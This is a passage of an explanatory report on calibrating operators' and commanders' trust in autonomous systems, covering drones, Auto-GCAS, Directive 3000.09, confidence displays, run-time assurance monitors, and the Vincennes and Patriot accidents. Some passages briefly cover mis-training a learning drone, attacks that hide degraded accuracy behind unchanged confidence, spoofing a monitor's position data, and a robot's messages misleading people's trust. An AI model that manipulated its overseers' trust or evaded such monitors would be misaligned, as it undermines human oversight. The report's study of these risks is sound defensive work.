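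The gap between the chevrons shows the pilot how soon the system will intervene, and she can compare that with what she sees through the canopy. She doesn't need to know how the system calculates that moment. On a low pass, she can watch the chevrons close, then pull up before they meet. Over many such passes, she can learn how the system judges danger, even if it never takes over.

Waiting until the last moment also avoids a common cause of disuse. Pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. If the system acted several seconds earlier, it would take the controls from pilots who were about to pull up anyway, and they would have good reason to want it switched off. But a late manoeuvre leaves little margin if the system's estimate of the ground's height is wrong.

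Auto-GCAS also exposes a conflict in the MITRE guide. The guide requires that automation always remain subordinate to the operator, but also that designers consider giving the machine final authority over some time-critical decisions. A system that waited for permission from an unconscious pilot would let her crash. Auto-GCAS leaves the decision with the pilot as long as she can still make it safely, which seems a sensible compromise.

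The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. The saves are strong evidence that it is trustworthy, but they don't establish that pilots' trust in it is well calibrated. To judge that, we would also want to know how often it intervened needlessly and how often pilots turned it off when they shouldn't have. Both this system and MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX could act against the pilot's inputs, but Boeing's pilot manuals didn't describe MCAS, and 737 MAX pilots had nothing like the chevrons to warn them that it was about to act.

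### Machines that keep learning

The drone's card describes the version the team tested. If the drone keeps learning in the valley, the card will slowly become wrong. The Defense Science Board says nobody can test such software exhaustively, because its behaviour changes with the data it takes in. It wants testing to continue for as long as the system is in use, with frequent small releases and a way to return to the previous version if users find the new one unacceptable. It proposes trying this first on logistics software, whose plans experts can quickly check.

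An improvement can leave some operators worse off. Suppose the team tests the drone on 1,000 people, 800 on cool ground and 200 on warm ground, before and after a month of learning.

| | Cool ground | Warm ground | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 740 of 800 (92.5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90% |
| After | 784 of 800 (98%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 92% |

The new version of the drone is two points better overall but twelve points worse on warm ground. An operator who heard only that it was better would trust it more on nights when the ground is warm, when she should trust it less because it performs worse than before.

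The service record that the Board proposes for machines could prevent this if it is detailed enough. The Board also describes a "design and training pedigree" that would help people anticipate new behaviour. For the drone, each entry would need the date and version, the data it learned from, and the conditions in which the team retested it. Above all, the entry would need to list anything the drone now does worse, because neural networks can lose old abilities as they learn new ones. People don't look for such losses in a soldier's record, since mountain training rarely makes a soldier worse at desert patrols.

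Each drone would need its own record, because two identical drones could differ after a month in different valleys. The record would also have to include anything an enemy might have taught the drone. The Board warns that an adversary could mis-train a learning system by exposing it to misleading situations. For example, smugglers could walk through the valley with sheep for a few weeks until the drone learned to ignore anyone with a flock.

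A simpler option, which the Board also mentions, is to limit a machine in the field to the behaviour it has already learned. The drone could collect data on patrol while engineers trained and tested the next version at base. Operators would then have a card that stayed valid until the next release, but the drone would adapt more slowly. That delay is usually worth accepting for a team that has to know what its machine will do tonight.

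### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on building and using weapons with autonomous functions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to November 2012. That version did not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the Defense Science Board explains that it required appropriate human judgement over the use of force and a much more rigorous review before anyone could develop such weapons. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approvals a weapon needs and a working group to oversee the process, though Breaking Defense reports that it imposed no major new limits.

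In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego credits the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, let people end their use and resist enemy manipulation. These aims closely match envelope statements, directability and red teaming.

The directive is about weapons, so an unarmed patrol drone could fall outside it even if armed soldiers went up the hill in response to its flags. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, addresses a related gap, arguing that the definition of an autonomous weapon needs updating if the department is to treat a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

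The 2023 text may already have been replaced, or may be soon, so anyone designing a weapon to it should check whether it is still in force. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

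A yearly review could help the rules keep up with machines that change quickly. Gallego (2026) worries about what a hurried revision might remove, and asks how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The risk of less testing is easy to underestimate, because a machine that makes no mistakes in 30 flights has the same recorded error rate as one that makes none in 60.

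## Calibrating trust at run time

The drone's card gives its operator separate figures for cool and warm ground, but it was printed before tonight's flight. The figures won't change if the camera lens fogs over or the herds move a week early. The operator's trust can also drift, perhaps because the drone has been right ten times in a row. Run-time calibration tries to keep up with such changes while the machine is working.

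### The calibration loop

In principle, software can do this by repeating five steps for each case:

1. Estimate the machine's chance of success on this case (P_auto).
2. Estimate the chance of success that the operator would give it (P_trust).
3. Compare the two. She over-trusts the machine if P_trust > P_auto, and under-trusts it if P_trust < P_auto.
4. If the gap could lead to a bad decision, change the display or the division of work.
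5. Find out what happened, update both estimates and go on to the next case.

P_trust is hard to measure, so *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* uses the operator's behavior instead. The method compares the operator's own chance of success, P_man, with the machine's, P_auto. The software treats it as over-trust if she relies on the machine when she would do better herself (P_man > P_auto), and as under-trust if she does the task herself when the machine would do better.

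This rule can give a different result from directly comparing the operator's trust with the machine's actual success rate. Suppose an operator thinks the machine will succeed 80% of the time, it actually succeeds 70% of the time, and she would succeed 60% of the time on her own. She over-trusts the machine by ten points, but relying on it is still her best choice, so the rule gives no warning. That is sensible while these figures hold, but if the machine's success rate drops to 55% and she still thinks it is above 60%, she will keep relying on it when she would do better alone.

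The rule also counts reliance on the machine as trust when the operator has other motives. An operator with another task to do may use a machine she knows is worse than she is. The paper suggests multiplying P_man by a factor for how much she wants to do the task by hand. If she would be right 86% of the time and the machine 50%, a factor of 0.5 reduces P_man to 43%, below the machine's 50%, and the warning disappears. Somebody has to choose that factor, and too low a value would suppress warnings she needs.

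### What the machine can report about itself

A machine can give at least five signals about how much people should rely on it. Suppose the drone's software was trained on data from a region where nine in ten groups on hillsides at 3 a.m. were smugglers. In the valley where it now flies, only one in ten are smugglers and the rest are shepherds. At 3 a.m., the drone sees a group of shepherds on a hillside.

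| Signal | Where it comes from | Reading tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in this case | The classifier's probability for its answer | 90% smugglers |
| Sensor health | Checks on the camera's focus, temperature and noise | Normal |
| Unfamiliar input | A comparison of the image with the training images | Familiar |
| Self-assessment | A second network that estimates whether the answer is right | 90% likely to be right |
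| Conflict with the operator | A comparison with what she has entered | She has entered "herds moving tonight" |

The first four signals don't detect the problem, even though each works as designed. The camera is working properly, and the image is familiar because people on a hillside look much the same in both regions. The classifier and the second network both learned from a region where "smugglers" was the right answer nine times out of ten.

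The check for unfamiliar input tests for a change in P(image), but the change here is in P(smugglers | image), which has fallen from 90% to 10%. The image, the camera and the training data contain no information about the valley's customs, so no calculation that uses only those three can detect the mistake.

The fifth signal can detect it because it uses information from outside the machine. It works only if the operator can enter what she knows in a form the software can compare with its own conclusion. It also fails when the person shares the machine's false assumption or, like the Patriot crew, has too little information to disagree.

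Outcomes can also reveal the error. Suppose the foot patrol checks five separate groups and at least four turn out to be shepherds. If the drone were right 90% of the time, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 2,000. In this valley, the chance is about 92%. So a handful of reports would usually expose the false assumption, provided the patrol finds out who the people were and someone enters that into the software.

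A separate program can also assess the machine from its record. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a test system for pilots whose aircraft dogfights under software control. An independent assessor estimates the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds from its earlier performance in similar situations, and the pilot's helmet display shows the figure. The estimate proved difficult to compute, and Taylor expects it will also need to use the software's self-assessment. The assessor also has to select which past fights count as similar, so it can make the same mistake as an operator who judges a machine by its track record.

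### Estimating what the operator thinks

Software can estimate trust from what the operator has seen the machine do. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simple formula:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount to β. Suppose an operator starts with α = 100 and β = 50, so her trust is 67%. If a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50, one success would raise her trust to 71%, while one failure would instead lower it to 50%. The method fits the starting values and the two amounts to each operator, using the operator's ratings during training and data from earlier operators.

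Guo and Yang tested this on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found three patterns, which they call the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever, so a single set of numbers won't suit everyone.

The formula has a consequence for calibration. If the machine always succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at:

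r × success amount / (r × success amount + (1 − r) × failure amount)

With the amounts above, an operator's trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time will settle at about 78%. More experience will not close the gap, because each failure counts for more than each success. The operator needs other evidence, such as a tally of the machine's results.

The formula assumes that the operator sees each success and failure and that the machine's reliability stays constant. Neither assumption holds for a drone whose flags nobody checks and whose accuracy falls on warm nights. The formula also leaves out everything else that can change her trust, such as a story from a colleague.

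A direct way to track an operator's trust is to ask her to report it. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people to score their trust while directing four or eight drones in a simulated search for tornado survivors. Participants could update their scores at any time, and the software's advice switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. They behaved in more trusting ways when their reported trust was high, which suggests that the score is a meaningful measure of trust. But an operator is least likely to update her score when she is busiest, which may be when her trust most needs checking.

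Taylor's system estimates the pilot's trust from heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and how often the pilot takes control. Collecting these measurements takes no extra effort from the pilot, but a racing heart during a dogfight may be due more to the stress of combat than to distrust of the software.

P_man is no easier to estimate. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) reviews several computational methods that a machine could use to judge how far to trust a human teammate. It reports that nobody had successfully tested any of them for this purpose in interaction with people. A loop that overestimates a tired operator could prompt her to take over at the wrong time.

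### Confidence displays and warnings

The simplest run-time aid is a display of the machine's changing confidence. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested such a display with two groups of 15 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight.

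The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They estimated the network's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, so the display may have helped them recover from bad advice as well as avoid it. The participants were professionals doing a realistic task, which is rare in this field.

Later results are less encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing people the machine's confidence did not help them use the machine more accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such information did not improve online workers' final answers either. Even when the machine's confidence is calibrated, it can mislead an operator who has information the machine lacks if it isn't aligned with her own confidence.

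A continuous display may also fail because people stop acting on it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* therefore tested warnings that appeared only when the software detected over-trust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or inspect a picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its reliability. People who inspected the pictures themselves in the storm were right 86% of the time.

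The software gave a warning if a participant chose the drone when manual inspection was better and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The results for the 116 people who got far enough were:

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
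| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the dark screen and the indicator. The written warning had by far the largest effect. People who received it were significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than those who received no warning, although the differences in the share of correct answers could be due to chance.

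A person who inspected everything by hand in the storm would have been right about 86% of the time, so even the written warning closed less than half of the gap. The software also never gave a false warning, because it didn't have to estimate P_auto or P_man. The researchers had set the drone's accuracy themselves and designed the pictures to be easy enough for people, which would rarely be possible in the field.

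It is also unclear whether the written warning changed people's trust. Someone who reads that a choice might not be a good idea can make the other choice without learning that the drone performs badly in storms. A better test would be to remove the warnings and see what the same people do in the next storm.

Taylor's pilots had similar preferences about timing. Some wanted to see the indicator of how the fight was going only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow.

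An attacker could exploit any display that operators learn to rely on. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that make a machine less accurate without changing the confidence it displays. The paper models an operator as someone who decides by recalling similar cases, giving the most weight to recent and frequent ones. If high confidence has preceded good results a hundred times, the operator may need to see several failures before doubting it. An attacker who strikes only occasionally could do a lot of damage before then.

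### Machines that assess themselves

The mixed results for confidence displays may partly reflect inaccurate confidence figures. A neural network's softmax probability can be high even for a photograph of an empty road. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to estimate confidence more accurately. It uses the features that the image classifier extracts and learns to output 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong.

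Sixteen engineers and scientists each worked through 50 pictures with a classifier that used softmax probabilities and 50 with one that used the second network. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time. The machine asked for help when it seemed likely to be wrong, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture. These were the averages for the first eight participants:

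| | Softmax probability | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times the person stepped in needlessly | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants also reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with self-assessment. In a second round, the other eight reported about 52% more. Since the two classifiers were equally accurate, people seem to have valued knowing when to step in, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

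The experiment's conditions favoured the method. The participants all had experience with AI and could see clear pictures of cats and ships, so a request for help nearly always reached someone who knew the answer. An operator who can't see in infrared might have no better answer than the machine. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in new situations.

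The rule for asking for help also had a weakness. An operator who over-trusts a machine is likely to ignore its requests, and this rule would then give her fewer of them. In the first round, the machine asked whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50% and fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request. After four ignored requests, the threshold would be 30%, so the machine would no longer ask about a picture on which its confidence was 40%.

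The second round replaced the threshold with a network that predicted whether the person would help, based partly on an estimate of their trust. That estimate took into account whether each of the classifier's answers had been right. Researchers in a laboratory know this immediately, but an operator on a hillside patrol may never find out.

### Levels of transparency

A machine can also display its reasons. Many experiments use a scheme with three levels, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes. At the first, the machine displays its goal or intention. The second adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds what it expects to happen if the operator follows it. For the supply helicopter, these might be:

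- **Level 1:** Take Route A to the outpost.
- **Level 2:** Route A is 15 minutes faster than Route B and adds one percentage point of risk.
- **Level 3:** The helicopter should land at 14:40 with 25 minutes of fuel left.

Chen and Barnes (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, report that team performance and trust calibration both improved as transparency increased in tests of an interface for managing robotic vehicles. Reviews cited in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggest that transparency can help people use machines more accurately without taking longer or feeling more burdened. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, from 2025, puts the effect in its research group's earlier experiments at 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium improvement. The lowest level of transparency had performed so consistently badly in earlier work that *Transparent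 Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared only the upper two levels.

These experiments can detect over-reliance because the machine is sometimes wrong. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, for example, the machine's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

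Operators can spot a false contextual assumption from the displayed reasons only if those reasons include the assumption. "Four people on a path at 3 a.m." is a true and sensible reason for a flag, but the operator can't tell from it that the software has ruled out shepherds. The operator could see this if the display added "Assumes few civilians are out after midnight."

Even when operators know how accurate each machine is, one faulty machine can also lower their trust in the reliable ones. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones. For some of them, one drone identified targets correctly only 70% of the time, while the other three were perfect. Students who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after every response trusted the faulty drone less than the others, but they still trusted the perfect drones less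 than students did when all four were perfect. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect on checking, with one faulty drone making informed participants check the three perfect ones more often than they needed to. In a related study, feedback combined with training in realistic scenarios gave the best checking rates.

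Explanations can also cause over-trust if they persuade people to accept wrong answers. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites recent experimental evidence that users often follow AI advice even when it contradicts other information or their own judgement. The study's measure of calibration can't establish whether explanations help with this, because it relies on users to report whether their trust matches what the system can do, and users who over-trust the system would probably say that it does.

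Explanations should therefore help most when they give the operator something to check. If the display reads "Risk on Route A: 2%, from this morning's threat map", she can check the map. A fluent paragraph on why Route A is best may only make her more confident, without giving her a way to check the claim.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some machines act too fast for displays or warnings to help. For these machines, engineers can use run-time assurance, in which a monitor tracks a complex controller and switches to a simpler, verified one before the machine does something unsafe.

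Suppose a learned controller flies the drone near a border that it must not cross. The drone flies at 20 metres per second, and a simple backup controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so the drone needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance twice a second, and the drone can travel 10 metres between checks, so the monitor hands control to the backup if the border is 60 metres away or less.

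The engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to analyse thoroughly. They can do this without understanding the learned controller or predicting what it will do. The F-16's ground collision system works similarly, with a pilot in place of the learned controller.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions. If false satellite signals make the border seem 30 metres further away than it is, the drone will stop 20 to 30 metres on the wrong side. A monitor should therefore determine position independently of the controller it checks, for example with a camera that recognises landmarks.

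Run-time assurance also works only for limits that engineers can state and measure. It can keep a machine on one side of a border, for example, but it can't stop the machine from mistaking shepherds for smugglers. Even a measurable limit can be hard to set. A monitor that braked for any object that might enter the car's path, whatever its classification, could have helped in Tempe. But it would also have braked for many people who were only waiting at the kerb, the kind of false alarm that Uber feared.

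With a monitor in place, the operator can trust the drone to stay on its side of the border and still doubt its judgement about people. She should also see how often the backup takes over. If that happens three times a night instead of once a month, something is wrong with the learned controller, even if the drone has never crossed the border.

### A procedure for disagreements

None of these aids tells an operator what to do when she and the machine disagree about a case. The procedure below is a synthesis of the accidents, experiments and calculations already described, and it still needs testing with real operators. It has four questions, which she can apply to the group on the hillside:

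1. **What did each side sense?** The drone has four warm, upright shapes on a path. The operator has the same picture and a radio message that herds are moving.
2. **What does each side assume?** The drone's software gives such groups a 90% chance of being smugglers. She gives them 10%.
3. **Which observation would settle it?** Shepherds should have sheep with them, so the drone can make a lower pass and look for animals.
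4. **What is safe meanwhile?** The drone can keep the group in view while the patrol waits.

The third question matters most, because many observations that seem useful would settle nothing. Counting the people again won't help if smugglers and shepherds travel in groups of the same size. A good observation is one that is much more likely if one side is right. Suppose a low pass would reveal sheep with 90% of shepherds and 5% of smugglers. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that the group are smugglers:

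| | Starting from the operator's 10% | Starting from the machine's 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep visible | 0.6% | 33% |
| No sheep visible | 51% | 99% |

If sheep are visible, both estimates favour shepherds. If not, both favour smugglers, though only just from the operator's starting point. One pass can therefore bring the two sides to the same conclusion, though they started 80 points apart and have not agreed on how common smugglers are. (This works only until smugglers learn to bring sheep.)

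No observation will settle disagreements about priorities, such as the one over the helicopter and the village, so the operator should pass them to the commander.

The safest action depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Interrupting a test to ask a question does little harm, but for the Patriot crew both waiting and firing could have been fatal. In cases like theirs, commanders need to decide in advance which evidence permits which action, because an operator can't work through four questions in ten seconds.

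Afterwards, she should record the disagreement and how it turned out. Ten such records from one valley could be more useful to the next operator than an overall accuracy figure, because they come from cases where trusting the wrong side would have mattered.

### Does engineering trust manipulate operators?

Matthew Bolton, a human factors researcher, objects that engineering trust manipulates operators. A designer who treats trust as a quantity to adjust may use any method that changes it, even one that gives the operator no good reason to trust the machine more or less. De Visser and colleagues' model of trust in teams explicitly includes deliberate attempts to influence a teammate's trust, whether they help or hamper calibration.

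*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) reports an experiment showing that a robot's messages can move people's trust in the wrong direction. Participants in an online search-and-rescue game decided in each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's results before seeing them. In one version the results were always good, but after the third round the robot began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately. The number of participants who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. In another version the results were always bad, but the robot apologised and promised to improve, and the number rose from 10 to 18.

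The messages moved trust in the wrong direction both times. The results are preliminary and the groups were small. The effect also wore off, as participants began to ignore the messages after about two rounds. Manipulating trust this way may therefore backfire in a long partnership, because an operator who has learned to ignore false warnings may also ignore a true one.

One reply to Bolton is that designers can't avoid influencing trust, because every display has some effect. Taylor warns, for example, that a poor interface can lower trust in software that performs well. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every kind, just as a doctor whose tone of voice will always affect a patient still shouldn't lie about the test results.

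A better reply is that a cue is legitimate if it gives the operator evidence about how far to trust the machine and would still help her if she knew why the designers included it. A thermometer beside the drone's flags meets both conditions, since it reads high when the ground is warm, whether that raises or lowers her trust, and knowing its purpose would not make it less useful. A friendly face that makes her like the drone does not, because it looks the same whether the ground is warm or cool, and she might discount it if she knew why it was there. By this standard, the warning in the pothole experiment was legitimate because it appeared only when the drone was less accurate than the participant, though it would have been better if it had mentioned the storm.

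Researchers also reply that they aim for accurate trust, not more of it. Taylor notes that calibration sometimes means telling a pilot to trust the software less. Warmsley and colleagues say they don't want simply to inflate trust, and their participants did make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But their title and first hypothesis are about increasing trust, and a company selling such a system would have a motive to stop once trust had increased. Bolton's objection is a good reason to judge these systems by the errors caught and missed, and not to count a rise in trust alone as evidence of success.

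If software estimates trust from an operator's physiological signals, the operator should also know what it measures and how it changes what he sees, and he should be able to switch that adjustment off. For example, the software might detect a pilot's racing heart, infer that he trusts it too little, and make the display more reassuring. If he doesn't know about this, he may take the new display as evidence that the fight is going well, even though it changed only in response to his pulse.

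## How commanders calibrate trust at one remove

The drone's operator can look at the pictures, read the ground temperature and order a lower pass. A commander responsible for ten such posts might get one line the next morning: "Post 4: three flags, one patrol sent, nobody found." She can't tell from that line whether the drone mistook warm rocks for people, the operator misread a good picture or the patrol arrived too late, so she has to judge the drone and its operator together.

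A commander's decisions also cover more machines than an operator's. If she misjudges a drone, the error affects ten valleys instead of one. She is also responsible for the result. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) points out that under the US Defense Department's ethics principles, people remain responsible for what AI systems do in combat and elsewhere. The Defense Science Board wanted commanders, as well as operators, to be able to tell whether a machine in the field is still working reliably.

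### Ten machines, one mistake

Suppose ten drones fly over the same convoy, and all ten report that it is military. The manufacturer trained them all on the same photographs, in which only military trucks had tarpaulins. All ten could therefore mistake civilian trucks with tarpaulins for military ones, so their agreement may be little better evidence than a single report.

Of every 1,000 convoys in the area, 100 are military, and the drones recognise them all. Of the 900 civilian convoys, 45 have tarpaulins, and every drone labels those 45 military. Each drone also mislabels the other 855 as military 5% of the time, but for reasons that vary from drone to drone, such as glare.

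| Drones that all say "military" | Chance the convoy is military | Chance if all their errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 69% | Almost 100% |

The second drone helps a lot because it rules out most of the mistakes due to glare. The other eight add one percentage point between them, and another hundred would add almost nothing. Suppose a foot patrol also recognises every military convoy and mistakes one civilian convoy in ten for a military one, for reasons unrelated to tarpaulins. If the patrol agreed with the drones, the chance that the convoy is military would rise from 69% to 96%. The commander should ask how the reports could all be wrong together before counting them. Buying a second brand of drone may not solve the problem, since image classifiers from different design families can make largely the same errors.

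A shared flaw also makes drones more likely to fail together. If each of ten drones independently fails on 1% of nights, two or more will fail on the same night about once in 230 nights, so a single spare will nearly always be enough. If they all fail on the same 1% of nights, the average number of failures is the same, but the spare won't help because it fails on those nights too.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the UK Post Office as an example of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Errors in accounting software that many users depended on led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People at the Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty.

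### The USS Vincennes

People can also share an error, and a commander who relies on their summaries may never see the data that contradict it. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, gave the crew correct data, but they misreported it to their captain. The Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, accepted a wrong classification from their machine.

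The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's recordings. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in the last minute, a crew member repeatedly reported over the ship's internal circuit that the airliner was descending towards them. Several others later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, although the system had shown 12,000 feet or more.

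The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his ship's two guns had jammed. The large screens in front of him couldn't display altitude in real time. He relied on an experienced officer to summarize the air situation, and that officer relied on the man making the reports. The console directly in front of the officer showed the altitude rising, but he didn't check it. He told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them."

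By then the crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Early in the flight, a crew member had picked up a military identification code and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment was still set to the area around the airfield, which military aircraft also used, so the code probably came from one of them. The system recorded only a code that airliners use, though a military aircraft could have transmitted the same code to disguise itself. Medical experts who advised the inquiry thought stress had led the crew to distort new information to fit the attack they expected.

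Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had all heard it on the same circuit, the four people were giving the captain only one report's worth of evidence, much as ten drones would if they all repeated the same report.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation and say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The inquiry supports only the weaker claim that Aegis recorded the altitude, speed and code correctly, leaving people to work out the rest. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted these data. The officer with the console trusted his colleagues and didn't look, so he failed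 to rely on Aegis, though his trust in it may have been high all along.

The computer's track numbering may also have contributed to the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, and the crew correctly answered that this track was descending. But the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned the original one to a US Navy jet. The 1988 inquiry had found no satisfactory explanation for the reports of a descent. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to this accident and to the Patriot shootdowns, although people also made errors.

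The captain of another ship, USS Sides, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing gradually and judged that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. His trust in that radar was justified, but he couldn't have known that its data wasn't reaching the captain of the Vincennes.

It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Crowe thought it probably was not, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

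### How the Army and the Navy organised human judgement

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can do nearly the same things. Both can identify aircraft automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services chose to use these functions.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
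| Normal way of working | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several trained sailors help to identify each contact, and can do so by hand |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills rather than judgement | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty |
| The study's description | "A bias towards the system" | "A bias towards the human" |
| Fatal error | Crews accepted wrong classifications in 2003 | The crew passed on a wrong altitude in 1988 |

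The Army made its choice because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy's approach gives people more room to catch a machine's errors, but also to introduce their own.

This comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in very different circumstances, with no count of the errors each approach prevented. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. It also contains a strong assumption of its own: if time is short and the contact doesn't return the correct identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who follow that rule still make the decision themselves, but they start from an assumption that somebody else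 chose.

Kahn and colleagues find a similar contrast in airliners. Airbus sets limits that pilots can't exceed, while Boeing lets pilots override the automation. Both companies have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if designers apply it consistently and explain it to users. A commander's choice between the machine and the crew may therefore matter less than whether the crew's training, displays and orders fit that choice.

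### How future officers respond to a machine's advice

Commanders also need to know whether their own people tend to over-rely on machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour briefing on AI might therefore make an officer overconfident, although the study compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

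Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant judged ten aircraft, had seven or ten seconds for each, and could usually change their answer after seeing the advice.

The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the public. (A summary table in the same paper gives 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's either way.) The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The public responded to neither distinction. Yet the two groups had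 almost the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the public had more reason to take advice from anyone, since they were right only 52% of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets.

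The cadets' response to "extensive testing" should also worry a commander. That description nearly doubled the rate at which they changed their minds, though any supplier could make the same claim. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but in this experiment the researchers varied the description independently of whether the advice was right.

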